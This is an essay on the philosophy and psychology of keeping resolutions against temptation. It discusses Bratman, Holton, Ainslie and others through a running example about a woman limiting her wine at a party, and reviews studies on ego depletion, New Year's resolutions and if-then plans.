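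He supports this with a thought experiment about a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, refusing the cigarette seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, smoking it seems harmless. Refusing seems worth the effort only when her future is in doubt. A little experimental evidence also supports this view. Kirby and Guastello told a third group, who chose one at a time, that their current choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. These students chose the larger sums more often than those who were told nothing, but less often than those who made all five choices at once.

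If Ainslie is right, people can keep their plans without obeying a norm of persistence. When Marta considers the whole series on day 10, she prefers to wait, so waiting doesn't go against her present preference. She can also focus on the smaller reward, reconsider her plan and still refuse the reward. Ainslie objects that Bratman and McClennen explain willpower as a refusal to reconsider, which leaves such cases unexplained.

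But on day 10 Marta has an even better option, which is to make an exception:

| What she expects to do | Value on day 10 |
|---|---|
| Take the smaller reward all four times | 46.8 |
| Take the larger reward all four times | 48.4 |
| Take the smaller reward today and the larger one the other three times | 55.1 |

She will wait only if she doubts that she can stop at one exception. Suppose that if she waits today, she is certain to wait on the other three occasions, and if she gives in, she will wait on either all three or none. Waiting today is then worth more than giving in only if she thinks that, after giving in, her chance of waiting on all three is below about one in five.

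Ainslie recognises this problem. An alcoholic may decide that drinking on New Year's Eve won't count, and then that her birthday won't either. He thinks the clear line between some drinking and none makes such excuses harder, whereas a dieter has to eat something and can always redraw the line. According to figures he cites, about half of alcoholics quit, but only 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off, though drinking and overeating differ in many other ways too.

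Some exceptions are harmless. Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman describe someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing will never keep her from finishing, so there is no particular second at which she must stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think she only needs to stop early enough to finish, whether or not she had planned when to stop.

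Ainslie's account could give Marta a reason to drink the toxin, if she saw it as a test of whether she could rely on any of her future resolutions. Pouring it away would then weaken her confidence in them. But she could easily tell herself that an offer from an eccentric billionaire was an exception.

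## Resolutions against temptation: why keeping them might be rational

Keeping an ordinary resolution would usually do Marta some good, unlike drinking the toxin. Suppose she has a party tonight and a talk to give at nine tomorrow morning, and at breakfast she resolves to have only one glass of wine. As in similar cases Bratman discusses, she can predict what will happen. By ten o'clock tonight she will judge that it would be better, all things considered, to have two or three more. Tomorrow she will again think that one was right, and she will regret the others if she drank them.

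At ten o'clock she judges, as she expected to, that it would be best to drink more. If she stops at one glass, she acts against that judgement, which looks like akrasia. If she drinks more, she gives up her resolution because of the very temptation she made it to resist, which looks weak.

A sophisticated chooser would have stayed at home, or bet a friend €100 that she would stop at one drink. *A Higher-Order Approach to Diachronic Continence* (Rioux, 2022) describes a marathon runner with the same problem. He expects to drink if he goes to a friend's wedding two days before a race.

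### Weakness of will and akrasia

Richard Holton distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia in his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), though philosophers have often treated them as the same thing. He defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the inclinations it was meant to defeat, according to Ginet's review of the book, also titled *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*.

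If Marta changes her mind at ten and has more wine, she is weak-willed but not akratic, because she does what she then thinks best. The akratic smoker isn't weak-willed in Holton's sense if she never resolved to quit. Holton thinks addicts are often both, because they break their resolutions while still thinking they should keep them.

In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, another review of the book, Ferrero (2012) finds the distinction convincing but doubts that resolutions are a special kind of intention, because nearly every plan has to survive some contrary mood and so most intentions are resolutions to some degree. Ferrero also points out that people may call someone weak-willed for losing her nerve or getting distracted, neither of which has to involve revising an intention.

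Holton's distinction explains how Marta can be weak-willed while doing what she thinks best, but it doesn't yet explain how refusing the wine could be rational.

### Not reopening the question

Holton's explanation starts from the idea that a resolution pairs two intentions. Marta intends to stop at one glass, and she also intends not to let anything deflect her from that intention. When a friend offers her the bottle, she can remember her resolution and even notice how good the wine smells, as long as she doesn't seriously reconsider what it would be best to do. If she doesn't reconsider, the shift in her judgement remains merely potential, so she has no new judgement to act against.

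Holton defends this refusal to reconsider much as Bratman defends habits of leaving plans alone. People generally do well if they keep their resolutions when they have learned nothing new. *Resolution and Resolve* (Bruxvoort, 2023) quotes Holton's guidelines. It is rational to tend not to reconsider a resolution when facing the temptation it was designed to overcome, or when one's judgement will be worse than it was when one made the resolution. It is rational to tend to reconsider if the reasons for the resolution no longer hold, if circumstances are importantly different from those one expected, or if one made an important mistake in forming it. Marta should therefore reconsider if she hears that her talk is cancelled, but not if someone offers her a better drink.

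These guidelines conflict in the toxin case. Once the money arrives, Marta no longer has her reason for resolving to drink the toxin, so she should reconsider. But she foresaw this the night before, so her wish to reconsider is also an anticipated temptation. Ginet suggests distinguishing this case from the party by how Marta judges the change of mind she expects. At breakfast, she thinks changing her mind at the party would be a mistake, so she can sensibly hope not to reopen the question, whereas the night before she is due to drink the toxin, she thinks changing her mind would be correct.

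Holton's proposal has two other difficulties. Sarah Paul doubts that people can easily stay in the state of mind it requires. Marta has to remember her resolution and her reasons for it, feel those reasons weaken, and still regard the question of what to do as settled. Paul thinks this borders on bad faith. Bratman objects that people often reconsider their resolutions and still keep them. Holton can't easily explain why that would be rational, because he thinks that if Marta has reconsidered and concluded that more wine is best, treating her resolution as a reason to refuse it would be bootstrapping.

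### Whether temptation reaches the second intention

The second intention is also useful only if temptation doesn't overcome it too. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, argues that whatever tempts Marta to give up the first intention tempts her just as strongly to give up the second. She assumes that temptation makes it seem that there is a reason to do the tempting thing. She also assumes that if someone seems to have a reason to pursue an end, she will seem to have an equally strong reason to take the only rational means to it. Suppose that Marta seems to have a reason of strength 30 to have another glass. The argument then has four steps:

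1. The only way of having another glass that would make sense to her is to have it intentionally, so she seems to have a reason of strength 30 to intend to have it.
2. She can't rationally intend this and also intend to stop at one, so she seems to have an equally strong reason to give up her intention to stop.
3. She can't rationally give up that intention without reconsidering it, so she seems to have an equally strong reason to reconsider.
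4. She can't rationally reconsider while intending not to, so she seems to have an equally strong reason to give up the second intention as well.

If Marta can support each intention with willpower of strength 20, both are likely to fail. Adding a third intention to protect the second wouldn't help, because the same argument would apply to it.

Holton could reply that a person can seem to have a reason to reopen a question without reopening it, and that intentions normally withstand some contrary reasons. But then the first intention might withstand them on its own, and it is unclear what the second adds.

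Liberman proposes replacing the second intention with a desire. On her account, Marta intends to stop at one glass and *wants* not to reconsider. The fourth step then fails, because people can rationally do things they want not to do, such as filing their taxes. The proposal also explains why some resolutions are stronger than others, since desires vary in strength.

But if Marta can rationally reconsider despite wanting not to, it is hard to see how that desire protects her resolution. Bruxvoort adds that temptation typically overwhelms other desires. Liberman thinks the desire not to reconsider can survive because Marta has a separate reason for it. She cares about being an effective agent who carries out her plans. Bruxvoort replies that effective agents don't keep every resolution. An athlete who never departs from her training plan is likely to injure herself or burn out.

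Liberman also looks for a general reason that would support the second intention without equally supporting the first, and finds no strong candidate. But Marta may know that she judges badly at parties. That gives her a reason not to decide at a party how many glasses to drink, even though it gives her no reason to prefer one glass to three.

### Disagreeing with oneself

At breakfast Marta thinks one glass is best, at the party she thinks three would be better, and tomorrow she will think one was best after all. This is a little like a disagreement among three people, with Marta at the party outvoted. Bratman considers whether she should therefore change her mind, but he isn't persuaded. At the party, Marta thinks her earlier and later judgements are mistaken, and it is unclear why she should care about agreeing with herself for its own sake.

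Rioux offers a better reason for her to give way. In one of Rioux's examples, Julia calculates that she owes a friend $60, but she knows she has taken a drug that is very likely to impair her arithmetic without her noticing. The drug hasn't affected her and her answer is right, but she still has good reason not to rely on the answer. The marathon runner is in a similar position at the wedding. He knows that committed runners often reach conclusions about drinking before a race that they later regret, and he can't tell whether he is doing so now.

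Rioux concludes that the runner should return to his earlier judgement and refuse the drink, even if his new judgement happens to fit the facts. If the runner can't give up the new judgement, he isn't fully rational, but he still does better to act against it.

On this view, Marta should keep her resolution because she has evidence that the judgement she makes at the party is the least reliable of the three, not merely because the other two outnumber it. That evidence gives her good reason to distrust the thought that one more glass won't hurt, but less reason to distrust news she can check, such as a message saying that the talk is cancelled.

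This reasoning also makes no use of Marta's resolution, as Bratman says of such reasoning in general. If she had judged at breakfast that one glass would be best but resolved nothing, she would have the same evidence that her judgement at the party was unreliable. So if resolving makes a difference, something other than this evidence must explain why.

### Regret and self-governance

Bratman's own account begins with whether a person will later regret what she did. If Marta stops at one glass, she won't regret it tomorrow, but she would regret drinking more. If she drinks the toxin, she will regret it, because she will have made herself ill for nothing. This no-regret test separates her resolution about wine from her intention to drink the toxin. The test is based on what she believed about the facts when she decided, so it doesn't matter if a power cut later cancels her talk.

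Bratman thinks tomorrow matters because Marta's plan to resist temptation extends beyond the party. It includes looking back on how she did, at what he calls "plan's end".

Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, objects that tempted people are often confident that giving in will make them very happy, and that they are sometimes right. If Marta would be glad tomorrow that she drank more, the test does not support stopping. Even if she would regret it, knowing this at the party may only mean knowing that she will disagree with herself tomorrow, and she already knew that at breakfast.

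In his later work, Bratman therefore adds another concern to Marta's standpoint at the party. Suppose she cares, for its own sake, about governing her life over time, as he says Sartre's young man does. In made-up numbers, more wine at ten o'clock is worth 10 to her and stopping is worth 7. If her concern with self-governance adds 5 to keeping her resolution, stopping is worth 12 and her standpoint favours it. Because she judges her options in light of what matters to her, her judgement can then favour stopping too, and refusing the wine is no longer akratic. If the concern adds only 2, stopping is worth 9, and she has another glass. She may still be governing herself at that moment, but not over the whole plan.

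This reasoning looks circular. Marta's concern with self-governance supports stopping only if stopping would count as governing herself over time. To govern herself over time, she also has to govern herself at the party, so her standpoint there has to favour stopping. But it does so only because of that same concern.

Bratman's formulation offers a solution by making the concern conditional and self-referential. The concern applies only if Marta's standpoint would favour keeping her resolution once the concern's own support was included. To check this, she provisionally adds the 5, which brings the support for her resolution to 12. Since 12 is more than 10, the condition holds and the 5 counts. If she could add only 2, the condition would fail and the concern would not apply. The condition also keeps the concern from becoming a wish to maximize self-governance, which would count against taking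 naps.

This seems to make the account consistent, but it helps only people who care enough about governing their lives over time. Paul thinks most people also value spontaneity and sometimes losing control. Rioux objects that even for those who have this concern, it is the wrong kind of reason to keep a resolution. Marta, for example, resolved to stop at one glass for the sake of her talk. If she now stops partly to avoid losing some self-governance, her concern makes giving in worse for her, much as a bet would.

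The strength of Marta's concern for governing her life over time can't separate the wine case from the toxin case either, because a strong enough concern might outweigh a day's illness. Bratman therefore keeps the no-regret test as part of his account of self-governance. Marta would later regret drinking the toxin, so drinking it wouldn't fit with her later attitudes in the way that self-governance over time requires.

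### Whether a resolution is itself a reason

A simpler explanation is that Marta's resolution gives her a reason to stop. Sun defends this view in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, using Sartre's example of a gambler who resolves to quit. At the gaming table the next day, the gambler finds that his resolution doesn't restrain him, and he changes his mind. Sun wants to explain what the gambler does wrong on that occasion, even if a single lapse wouldn't ruin his plans.

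Sun thinks a resolution gives a person a reason in much the same way as a promise does. If someone promises to meet a friend at the airport, the friend can plan on being met. Similarly, Marta's resolution assures her that she can go to the party and still give a good talk. If she then drinks too much, she has given herself that assurance carelessly. Her judgement at the party is mistaken if it leaves out a weighty reason her resolution gave her. Sun accepts that Marta would be akratic if she acted against that judgement, but thinks this could still be more rational than acting on it.

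Sun answers the bootstrapping objection by pointing out that people accept that promises give reasons without worrying that promises can justify anything. A promise to meet a friend's flight no longer gives a reason to go to the airport if the flight is cancelled, and a change of circumstances can cancel a resolution in the same way. A resolution to watch television, made by someone who knows they should work, gives only a weak reason because it lacks the authority of a resolution that represents the person's own point of view.

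However, a promise differs from a resolution because the person who receives it can release the person who made it. Liberman mentions this power of release as a ground for doubting that people can make promises to themselves. At the party, only Marta can release herself from her resolution, and she has a motive to do so because she would like another glass.

Bales and Handfield (2021), in *Resolutions provide reasons*, think resolutions provide a different kind of reason, a second-order reason to disregard other reasons or give them less weight. In their example, the Cookie Monster resolves to eat cookies only at weekends. On Monday he sees some cookies and comes to believe, falsely, that he could stop after one. His resolution gives him a reason to disregard how delicious the cookies are. On this view, Marta's resolution reduces the 10 for more wine and adds nothing to the 7 for stopping.

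One argument for keeping resolutions is that people do better if their resolutions motivate them, and that when people succeed because of how they act, this is some evidence that they are acting rationally. Such evidence can mislead, as in Parfit's example of a man who defeats a robber by taking a drug that makes him irrational.

Bales and Handfield respond to bootstrapping by arguing that a resolution provides reasons only if it was rational to form and is still rational to keep. Resolving to do something foolish is seldom rational. If someone resolves to take one of two equally good jobs, and the other job's pay then rises, she should drop the resolution. And even if Marta could rationally resolve to drink the toxin, she should drop that resolution once the money arrives, because it has served its purpose.

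These answers are convincing, but they depend heavily on the condition that a resolution is still rational to keep. At ten o'clock, Marta needs to know whether her resolution meets that condition. Bales and Handfield doubt that a simple theory could settle such questions, and they treat it as a platitude that people should typically keep sensible resolutions when they face temptations they foresaw.

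### Character and the third small glass

Bruxvoort doubts that any extra intention or desire can reliably prevent temptation, because she thinks temptation is part of a person's own thinking and involves reasons, some of them good. She thinks it is better to become less easily tempted, a virtue she calls "resolve". In her view, resolve shapes what people want as well as how they deliberate. For example, someone who wants to enjoy running might start by listening to her favourite dance music as she runs. If she pays attention to what is good about running, she may come to like it for its own sake.

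Marta might similarly learn to enjoy parties without much wine. That is good advice for next year, but Bruxvoort mostly sets aside the question of whether refusing a second glass tonight would be rational. Bruxvoort still thinks resolutions are useful for marking which intentions a person shouldn't revise lightly.

Schwenkler argues that people can give in to temptation without changing their minds. He describes deciding to finish a section of a paper before he teaches at noon. He then gets coffee, answers emails, reads a chapter of a new book and tidies his bibliography. By noon, he has added only a paragraph and a footnote, although he never decided not to write.

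If Marta had resolved "not to drink too much", she could do something similar. She might have a second glass because she has eaten, and a third because it is small. She never decides to drink too much, so refusing to reconsider her resolution won't help. The prospect of regret won't help either, because she doesn't think she is doing anything she will regret. This also differs from akrasia as philosophers usually understand it, since she doesn't judge that she should refuse the third glass.

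"One glass" is a safer resolution, but even that becomes vague if the host keeps topping up the glass. Schwenkler agrees that precise rules often help, but he thinks nobody can list in advance every way of failing to carry out a decision. Very strict rules can also defeat their purpose, as when a writer forbids himself any breaks and then rushes his work so that he can take them again. People also need the practical wisdom to recognise what they are doing, which is harder when they are tempted because they find excuses.

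### What happens to her judgement

These philosophers disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about what happens to Marta's judgement at the party.

| What happens at the party | Who can explain why she should stop at one |
|---|---|
| She never reopens the question | Holton, and Bratman agrees that this is often sensible |
| She reopens it and wrongly concludes that more wine won't affect her talk | Rioux, if she has reason to distrust her judgement; Sun; Bales and Handfield; Bratman, if she cares enough about self-governance |
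| She reopens it and judges correctly, but has reason to distrust her judgement | Rioux; Bratman, on the same condition |
| She reopens it with a clear head and no reason to distrust herself, but will think differently tomorrow | Bratman, on the same condition; Sun, if her resolution gives her a weighty enough reason |
| She doesn't notice that she is breaking her resolution | None of them; Schwenkler thinks she needs to see what she is doing |

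The disagreement is sharpest when Marta has a clear head. Holton's defence no longer applies because Marta has reconsidered, and Rioux's doesn't apply because she has no evidence that her judgement is unreliable. Such cases may be rarer than they seem, because if Marta expects to change her mind again tomorrow, that is some evidence that she is making a mistake tonight.

But she may not be making a mistake. Perhaps she cares more about her friends tonight and will care more about her work tomorrow, and neither priority is wrong. Then only her connection to her earlier decision could favour stopping. Sun thinks this connection resembles a promise, while Bratman thinks it matters because she wants to govern her life over time. If she has no such desire and can release herself from her resolution, it is hard to say what mistake she would make by having another glass.

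## How well people keep intentions and resolutions

There is a fair chance that Marta will have another glass, whether or not it would be a mistake. Psychologists have often asked people what they intend to do and checked later whether they did it. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports a correlation of about 0.53 between the strength of people's intentions and what they go on to do, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The figure comes from Sheeran's 2002 synthesis of ten earlier reviews, covering 422 studies.

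Intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes or personality do, but they account for only about 28 per cent of the differences in what people do (a correlation of about 0.53). For exercise, Yang, Li and Liu (2025) found a lower correlation between intention and behaviour, 0.41, in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, which combines 92 studies of 47,548 people.

Most of the gap between intentions and actions comes from people who intend to act and then don't. Sheeran found that about 47 per cent of people who intend to do something fail to do it, according to *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong*.

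### What changing an intention achieves

A correlation can't show that intentions cause behaviour. Someone who has run every morning for years will intend to run tomorrow and probably will, but largely out of habit. A leaflet might give her neighbour the same intention without giving him the habit. In 2006 Webb and Sheeran therefore reviewed 47 experiments in which researchers had changed people's intentions. A medium-to-large change in intentions led to a change in behaviour of only 0.36 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. A difference of 0.36 means that the average person in the group with stronger intentions does more than about 64 per cent of the other group.)

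This effect can't be compared directly with the correlation of 0.53, because the two figures measure different things. If intentions caused the whole correlation, raising them by one standard deviation would raise behaviour by 0.53 standard deviations, but the experiments raised them by less than that. Psychologists conventionally call a change of 0.5 standard deviations medium and 0.8 large, so suppose intentions rose by 0.65, midway between the two. Behaviour should then rise by 0.53 × 0.65 = 0.34, close to what the experiments found. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that habits and other common causes explain most of the correlation, although some of the programmes may also have changed behaviour in ways that didn't involve intentions.

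People fail to act on their intentions for reasons that often have little to do with temptation. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8 per cent of healthy young people forgot to do what they intended after a delay of five seconds, and 24 per cent forgot when they had to divide their attention. Others neglect the means to what they intend, which is the kind of incoherence Bratman describes. For example, even people who strongly intend to use a condom don't always make sure they have one. Still others have second thoughts when the time comes, as Marta does at the party.

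The best predictor of whether someone will act on an intention is whether she states the same intention both times researchers ask. This predicts behaviour better than how certain she says she is. This finding fits Bratman's view that intentions work partly by resisting reconsideration. But an intention may also last because the person's reasons and circumstances haven't changed, and those might have led her to act anyway.

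### How temptation changes people's judgement

Holton's defence of not reopening the question depends on what happens to people's judgement when they are tempted. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he draws on experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel. A child could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait for an adult to come in and get two. Children did far worse at waiting when they could see either reward, although Mischel had expected the sight of the two cookies to help. The children who succeeded covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap.

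Holton thinks that seeing the cookies made the children reconsider. Experiments by Karniol and Miller fit his explanation more closely. When children concentrated on the benefits of holding out, they were more likely to give in, because under temptation they judged those benefits less valuable. This happened only when the rewards for waiting and giving in were broadly comparable. When waiting brought a much larger reward, thinking about that reward seemed to help them wait.

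If adults are similar, Marta should be careful about going over her reasons at the party. A slightly better talk may seem less important at ten o'clock than it did at breakfast, so reminding herself of it could weaken her resolution. If her job depended on the talk, the reminder would be more likely to help.

These experiments don't show that people give in because they reconsider. Seeing a cookie could make a child want it more without her reconsidering whether to wait. Holton acknowledges that the child who fell asleep didn't need much willpower.

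It is also unclear how far people can choose not to reconsider a resolution, since trying not to think about something tends to make them think about it more. Holton answers that most people can't stop themselves from thinking of the number two when told not to, but can easily avoid doing a long multiplication in their heads, because it takes several steps. Marta may be unable to keep the wine out of her mind but able to avoid working out whether to drink it. Holton knew of no studies that tested this.

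### Whether willpower tires

Holton also argues that willpower is a separate faculty that, like a muscle, takes effort to use, tires in the short run and grows stronger with exercise. His evidence came mainly from research on "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. In one experiment, people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on a set of puzzles. In another, people who had hidden their emotions during a film let go of a handgrip sooner. Holton thought it would be odd for resisting chocolate to weaken a resolution about puzzles unless both drew on the same faculty.

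Later research has greatly weakened this evidence. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, note that their own review of published experiments had put the effect at 0.62 standard deviations. When another team corrected for the tendency of small studies to produce large estimates, the effect fell almost to zero.

Several groups have since run the same kind of experiment at many sites at once. Hagger and Chatzisarantis led one in 2016. The others appear in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020), Vohs and colleagues' *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), and Dang, Xiao and colleagues' *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025).

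| Year | Where | People | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 23 laboratories | 2,141 | 0.04 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.15) |
| 2020 | 12 laboratories | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| 2021 | 36 laboratories | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| 2025 | 14 samples | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the replication's task may not have depleted anyone's self-control. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every "e" in a text and then had to follow rules that often forbade it. The replication left out the first stage, so people had no habit to override. But Vohs and colleagues used two other procedures and also found no significant effect in their main analysis. Their data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect size of around 0.3.

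The 2025 study differs mainly in how hard people had to work. They spent 30 to 40 minutes on a task where they had to look away from a sudden signal, then did a second task where they had to hold back a response. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a defence of the theory of ego depletion, also stresses longer and more demanding tasks, and describes the effect as well established.

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who once worked on ego depletion and became one of its critics, accepts the new result. But in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* he argues that it shows ordinary tiredness and doesn't validate the hundreds of earlier studies that used brief tasks. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Inzlicht points out that doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day. But in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*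 (2025), Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues looked for a decline in the quality of medical judgements at a national telephone advice service and found no evidence of one.

For Marta, refusing one glass probably won't make it noticeably harder to refuse the next, though a long day at work might. Even then, Inzlicht notes, the leading theories of fatigue hold that tired people become less *willing* to make an effort, not less able. In *No longer able to or no longer wanting to?*, Kilger, Reis and Friese (2023) ask whether the same is true when people break intentions in daily life. Holton himself thought that people usually stop resisting before they have to, like someone who lets go of a handgrip because it hurts. But if Marta gives in because resisting no longer seems worth the effort, a valuationist can explain that without a separate faculty of willpower.

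### Meeting fewer temptations

People who reach their goals may need little willpower because they have less to resist. In *What's So Great About Self-Control?*, Milyavskaya and Inzlicht (2017) followed 159 first-year students at McGill University, each of whom named four goals for the semester. For a week, they texted the students five times a day to ask whether they had just felt a desire, how strong it was, how much it conflicted with each goal and how hard they had tried to resist it. At the end of the semester, 107 of the students reported their progress.

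Students who had felt stronger temptations made less progress. How hard they had tried to resist made no detectable difference. A model in which effort had no effect fitted the data about 24 times better than one that allowed for an effect. The results were mostly similar when the researchers counted successful resistance instead of effort.

Milyavskaya and Inzlicht's data don't fully support their conclusion that people should remove temptations from their surroundings. The estimated link between temptation and progress was −0.50, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.98 to −0.02, so the true relationship could be very strong or close to zero. Students who faced less temptation overall made more progress than other students, but this may reflect something else about them, such as how much they enjoyed their work. Individual students did no better on the goals for which they faced less temptation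 than on their other goals. The researchers also didn't change anyone's surroundings.

*Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, Friese and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis, has the same limitation. It combined four datasets on 559 people, including the McGill students. People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported weaker conflicts between their desires and their goals, but when they did feel a conflict, they gave in about as much as anyone else. They were also more likely to indulge desires that didn't conflict with their goals, so they weren't simply self-denying.

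Wenzel and colleagues had planned to call the first pattern "strategic avoidance", but changed the name because they had measured only how strong the conflicts felt, not whether people avoided them. They describe earlier studies in which people with good self-control chose quieter places to work or kept further away from temptations, but the results were mixed and some of the studies were too small. So it isn't clear whether such people avoid temptations, such as wine at a party, or face them and feel little desire. Bruxvoort's virtue of resolve is closer to feeling little desire.

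### New Year's resolutions

New Year's resolutions show how well people keep intentions outside the laboratory, since people choose them for themselves and have a year to carry them out. In a study from the 1980s, Norcross and Vangarelli followed 200 people who had made one. After a week 77 per cent were still keeping it, after six months 40 per cent, and after two years 19 per cent. Those who succeeded reported more willpower and more "stimulus control", which means arranging one's surroundings to prompt the right behaviour.

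Oscarsson, Carlbring and colleagues (2020), in *A large-scale experiment on New Year's resolutions*, recruited 1,066 people in Sweden at the end of December 2016 and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received only brief general information. The second also had to name someone who would support them, and received monthly follow-ups and an email of exercises for coping with setbacks. The third received all of this plus three more emails and advice on setting goals. People rated their own success from 0 to 100 per cent, and the researchers counted a rating of 70 or more as success.

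In January, 89 per cent of those who replied were succeeding, and in December 55 per cent were. Only 69 per cent replied in December, and if everyone who didn't reply had failed, the success rate would be about 38 per cent. The participants had volunteered for a study of resolutions, so they were probably keener than most people. Nobody checked their answers, and someone who has resolved to "take better care of herself" can easily rate her success at 70 per cent.

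The group with some support did slightly better than the group with none, by 0.22 standard deviations, but the group with the most support did no better than the group with none. This may be partly because the researchers had told the group with the most support to make their goals specific and set six interim goals, which gave them more ways to notice that they were failing.

People also succeeded more often with resolutions to do something (59 per cent) than with resolutions to avoid something (47 per cent), such as "Stop at one glass". However, people mostly chose which kind to make, and the third group, whom the researchers had asked to phrase their goals positively, did no better overall. Rewording a resolution may therefore achieve little.

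None of this shows how the same people would have done without a resolution. The closest comparison is a 2002 study by Norcross and colleagues, summarised by Oscarsson and colleagues. It followed 159 people who had made a resolution and 123 who wanted to solve a similar problem later. After six months, 46 per cent of the first group reported success, compared with 4 per cent of the second. But the second group had put off changing, so they were presumably less ready to change.

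### Resolving, avoiding or not reopening the question

The case for resolving is the strongest of the three, because experiments show that people who come to intend something are more likely to do it. But those experiments don't separate deciding to act from coming to think that the action is a good idea, so someone who explains action by desire could say that the second accounts for the whole effect. Avoiding temptation is sensible advice, and people's reports about their lives give it some support, but the studies of daily life haven't shown that people told to avoid temptation do better.

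Holton's advice not to reopen the question rests on less direct evidence. It fits how the children's judgement changed as they waited, and it doesn't require that willpower gets used up. Researchers could test it by giving people who had made the same resolution the same temptation, and asking some to remind themselves of the resolution and others to reconsider whether to keep it. If the second group gave in more often, that would be good evidence for Holton's view that reconsidering is dangerous. If both groups did equally well, Bratman's observation that people often reconsider a resolution and keep it anyway would be a bigger problem for Holton's account.

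## If-then plans: how they work and how much they help

Marta would have to remind herself of her resolution and reconsider it at the party, while a friend holds out the bottle. She could instead decide at breakfast what to do when that happens: "If someone offers me more wine, I will ask for sparkling water." The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls this an implementation intention, an if-then plan that ties a response to a specified situation. "I intend to stop at one glass" is a goal intention, because it specifies a result but not when or how to act.

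*If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) describes an old dispute about how intentions work. Kurt Lewin thought that an intention works much like a need, while Narziss Ach thought it was only a mental link between an expected situation and a response. Each had evidence, and neither won. Reviewing the dispute in 1993, Gollwitzer suggested that people have two types of intention, and that one type helps them carry out the other.

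Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran, in *Changing Behavior Using the Model of Action Phases*, explain how psychologists usually test the effect of if-then plans. Suppose the task is a maths test. One group only hears about the test, a second also forms the intention to do well, and a third forms that intention and adds a plan, such as "As soon as I have solved one problem, I will move on to the next." The second and third groups have the same goal, so a difference between them should show what the plan adds.

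### Noticing the moment to act

Gollwitzer's theory is that naming a situation in an if-then plan makes the situation easier to notice, and that linking a response to it lets the response start without further deliberation.

Aarts and colleagues tested the first of these in 1999. They asked people to pick up a food coupon on their way to the cafeteria after the session, and some also planned when, where and how to do it. Before leaving, everyone took a test in which they decided quickly whether strings of letters were real words. The planners were faster at recognising words that described the situation in their plan. Later, 80 per cent of them collected the coupon, compared with 50 per cent of the others. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015), in *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, report that planning no longer made a significant difference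 to whether people collected the coupon when the researchers allowed for how quickly they recognised the words.

That fits the idea that planning helps by making the cue easier to notice. But the researchers didn't control how quickly people recognised the words. Those who took their plan most seriously might have been both quicker at the word test and more determined to get the coupon.

Making the planned moment easier to notice should help most when people would otherwise forget to act. Orbell and colleagues (1997) asked some women to plan when and where they would examine their breasts for lumps in the following month. Of these women, 64 per cent examined themselves, compared with 14 per cent of the others. Among the women without a plan who didn't examine themselves, 70 per cent said they had forgotten.

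### Starting without a second decision

If an if-then plan makes a response automatic, the response should take little attention. In experiments by Brandstätter and colleagues, people had to press a button when they saw a number but not when they saw a letter, while also doing another task, such as memorising meaningless syllables. Some planned to press especially fast if the number was 3. These planners responded to the 3 faster, and it made no difference whether the other task was easy or hard.

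Another sign of automatic action is that it doesn't need a conscious decision. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer, in *Goal Implementation*, describe an experiment in which people sorted shapes into round and angular ones. Some had planned to press the right-hand button particularly fast if they saw a triangle. When a triangle flashed too briefly for them to see it consciously, they were quicker to classify the angular shape that followed. People who had only the goal of sorting shapes didn't show this effect.

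Webb and Sheeran tested both processes together with the made-up word "avenda". Some people planned to press a button especially fast when they saw it, while others spent 30 seconds getting used to the word. The researchers then flashed words on a screen for 17 milliseconds each. After a flash of "avenda", the planners were quicker to recognise the word "press", which suggests that the plan had linked the two in their minds. They also recognised "avenda" faster and found it sooner in word-search puzzles. The faster recognition and the stronger link each explained part of their advantage in the puzzles.

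These effects don't always appear. In *The Best Laid Plans*, Sas, Hamilton and Hagger (2022) gave 142 students a task based on the one with numbers and letters. Half planned to respond faster to the number 5 and recited the plan ten times, while the others wrote the number down five times. The plan had no detectable effect on reaction times, whether or not the students were usually planners. However, they had no second task to do at the same time, and if-then plans usually help more when a task is difficult.

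### Settling things in advance

Much of this fits Bratman's picture of planning. Marta's if-then plan fills in part of a larger plan by giving her a way to stop at one glass. It also lets her think ahead at breakfast, when she has time and a clear head. Because it applies each time someone offers her wine, it resembles a policy that lasts one evening.

Like Bratman, Gollwitzer and the psychologist Heinz Heckhausen believe that deciding changes what people think about. They compare a decision to Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon. People weigh their options with a fairly open mind before they decide, but afterwards they concentrate on when, where and how to act, and pay less attention to information that might threaten the decision.

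A plan's effect also depends on the goal it serves. In one study, a plan for when and where to study helped students who strongly intended to study but not those whose intention was weak. In another, the effect disappeared after the experimenters told people they no longer needed to reach the goal. Similarly, Marta loses her reason for taking the bus if the airline cancels her flight.

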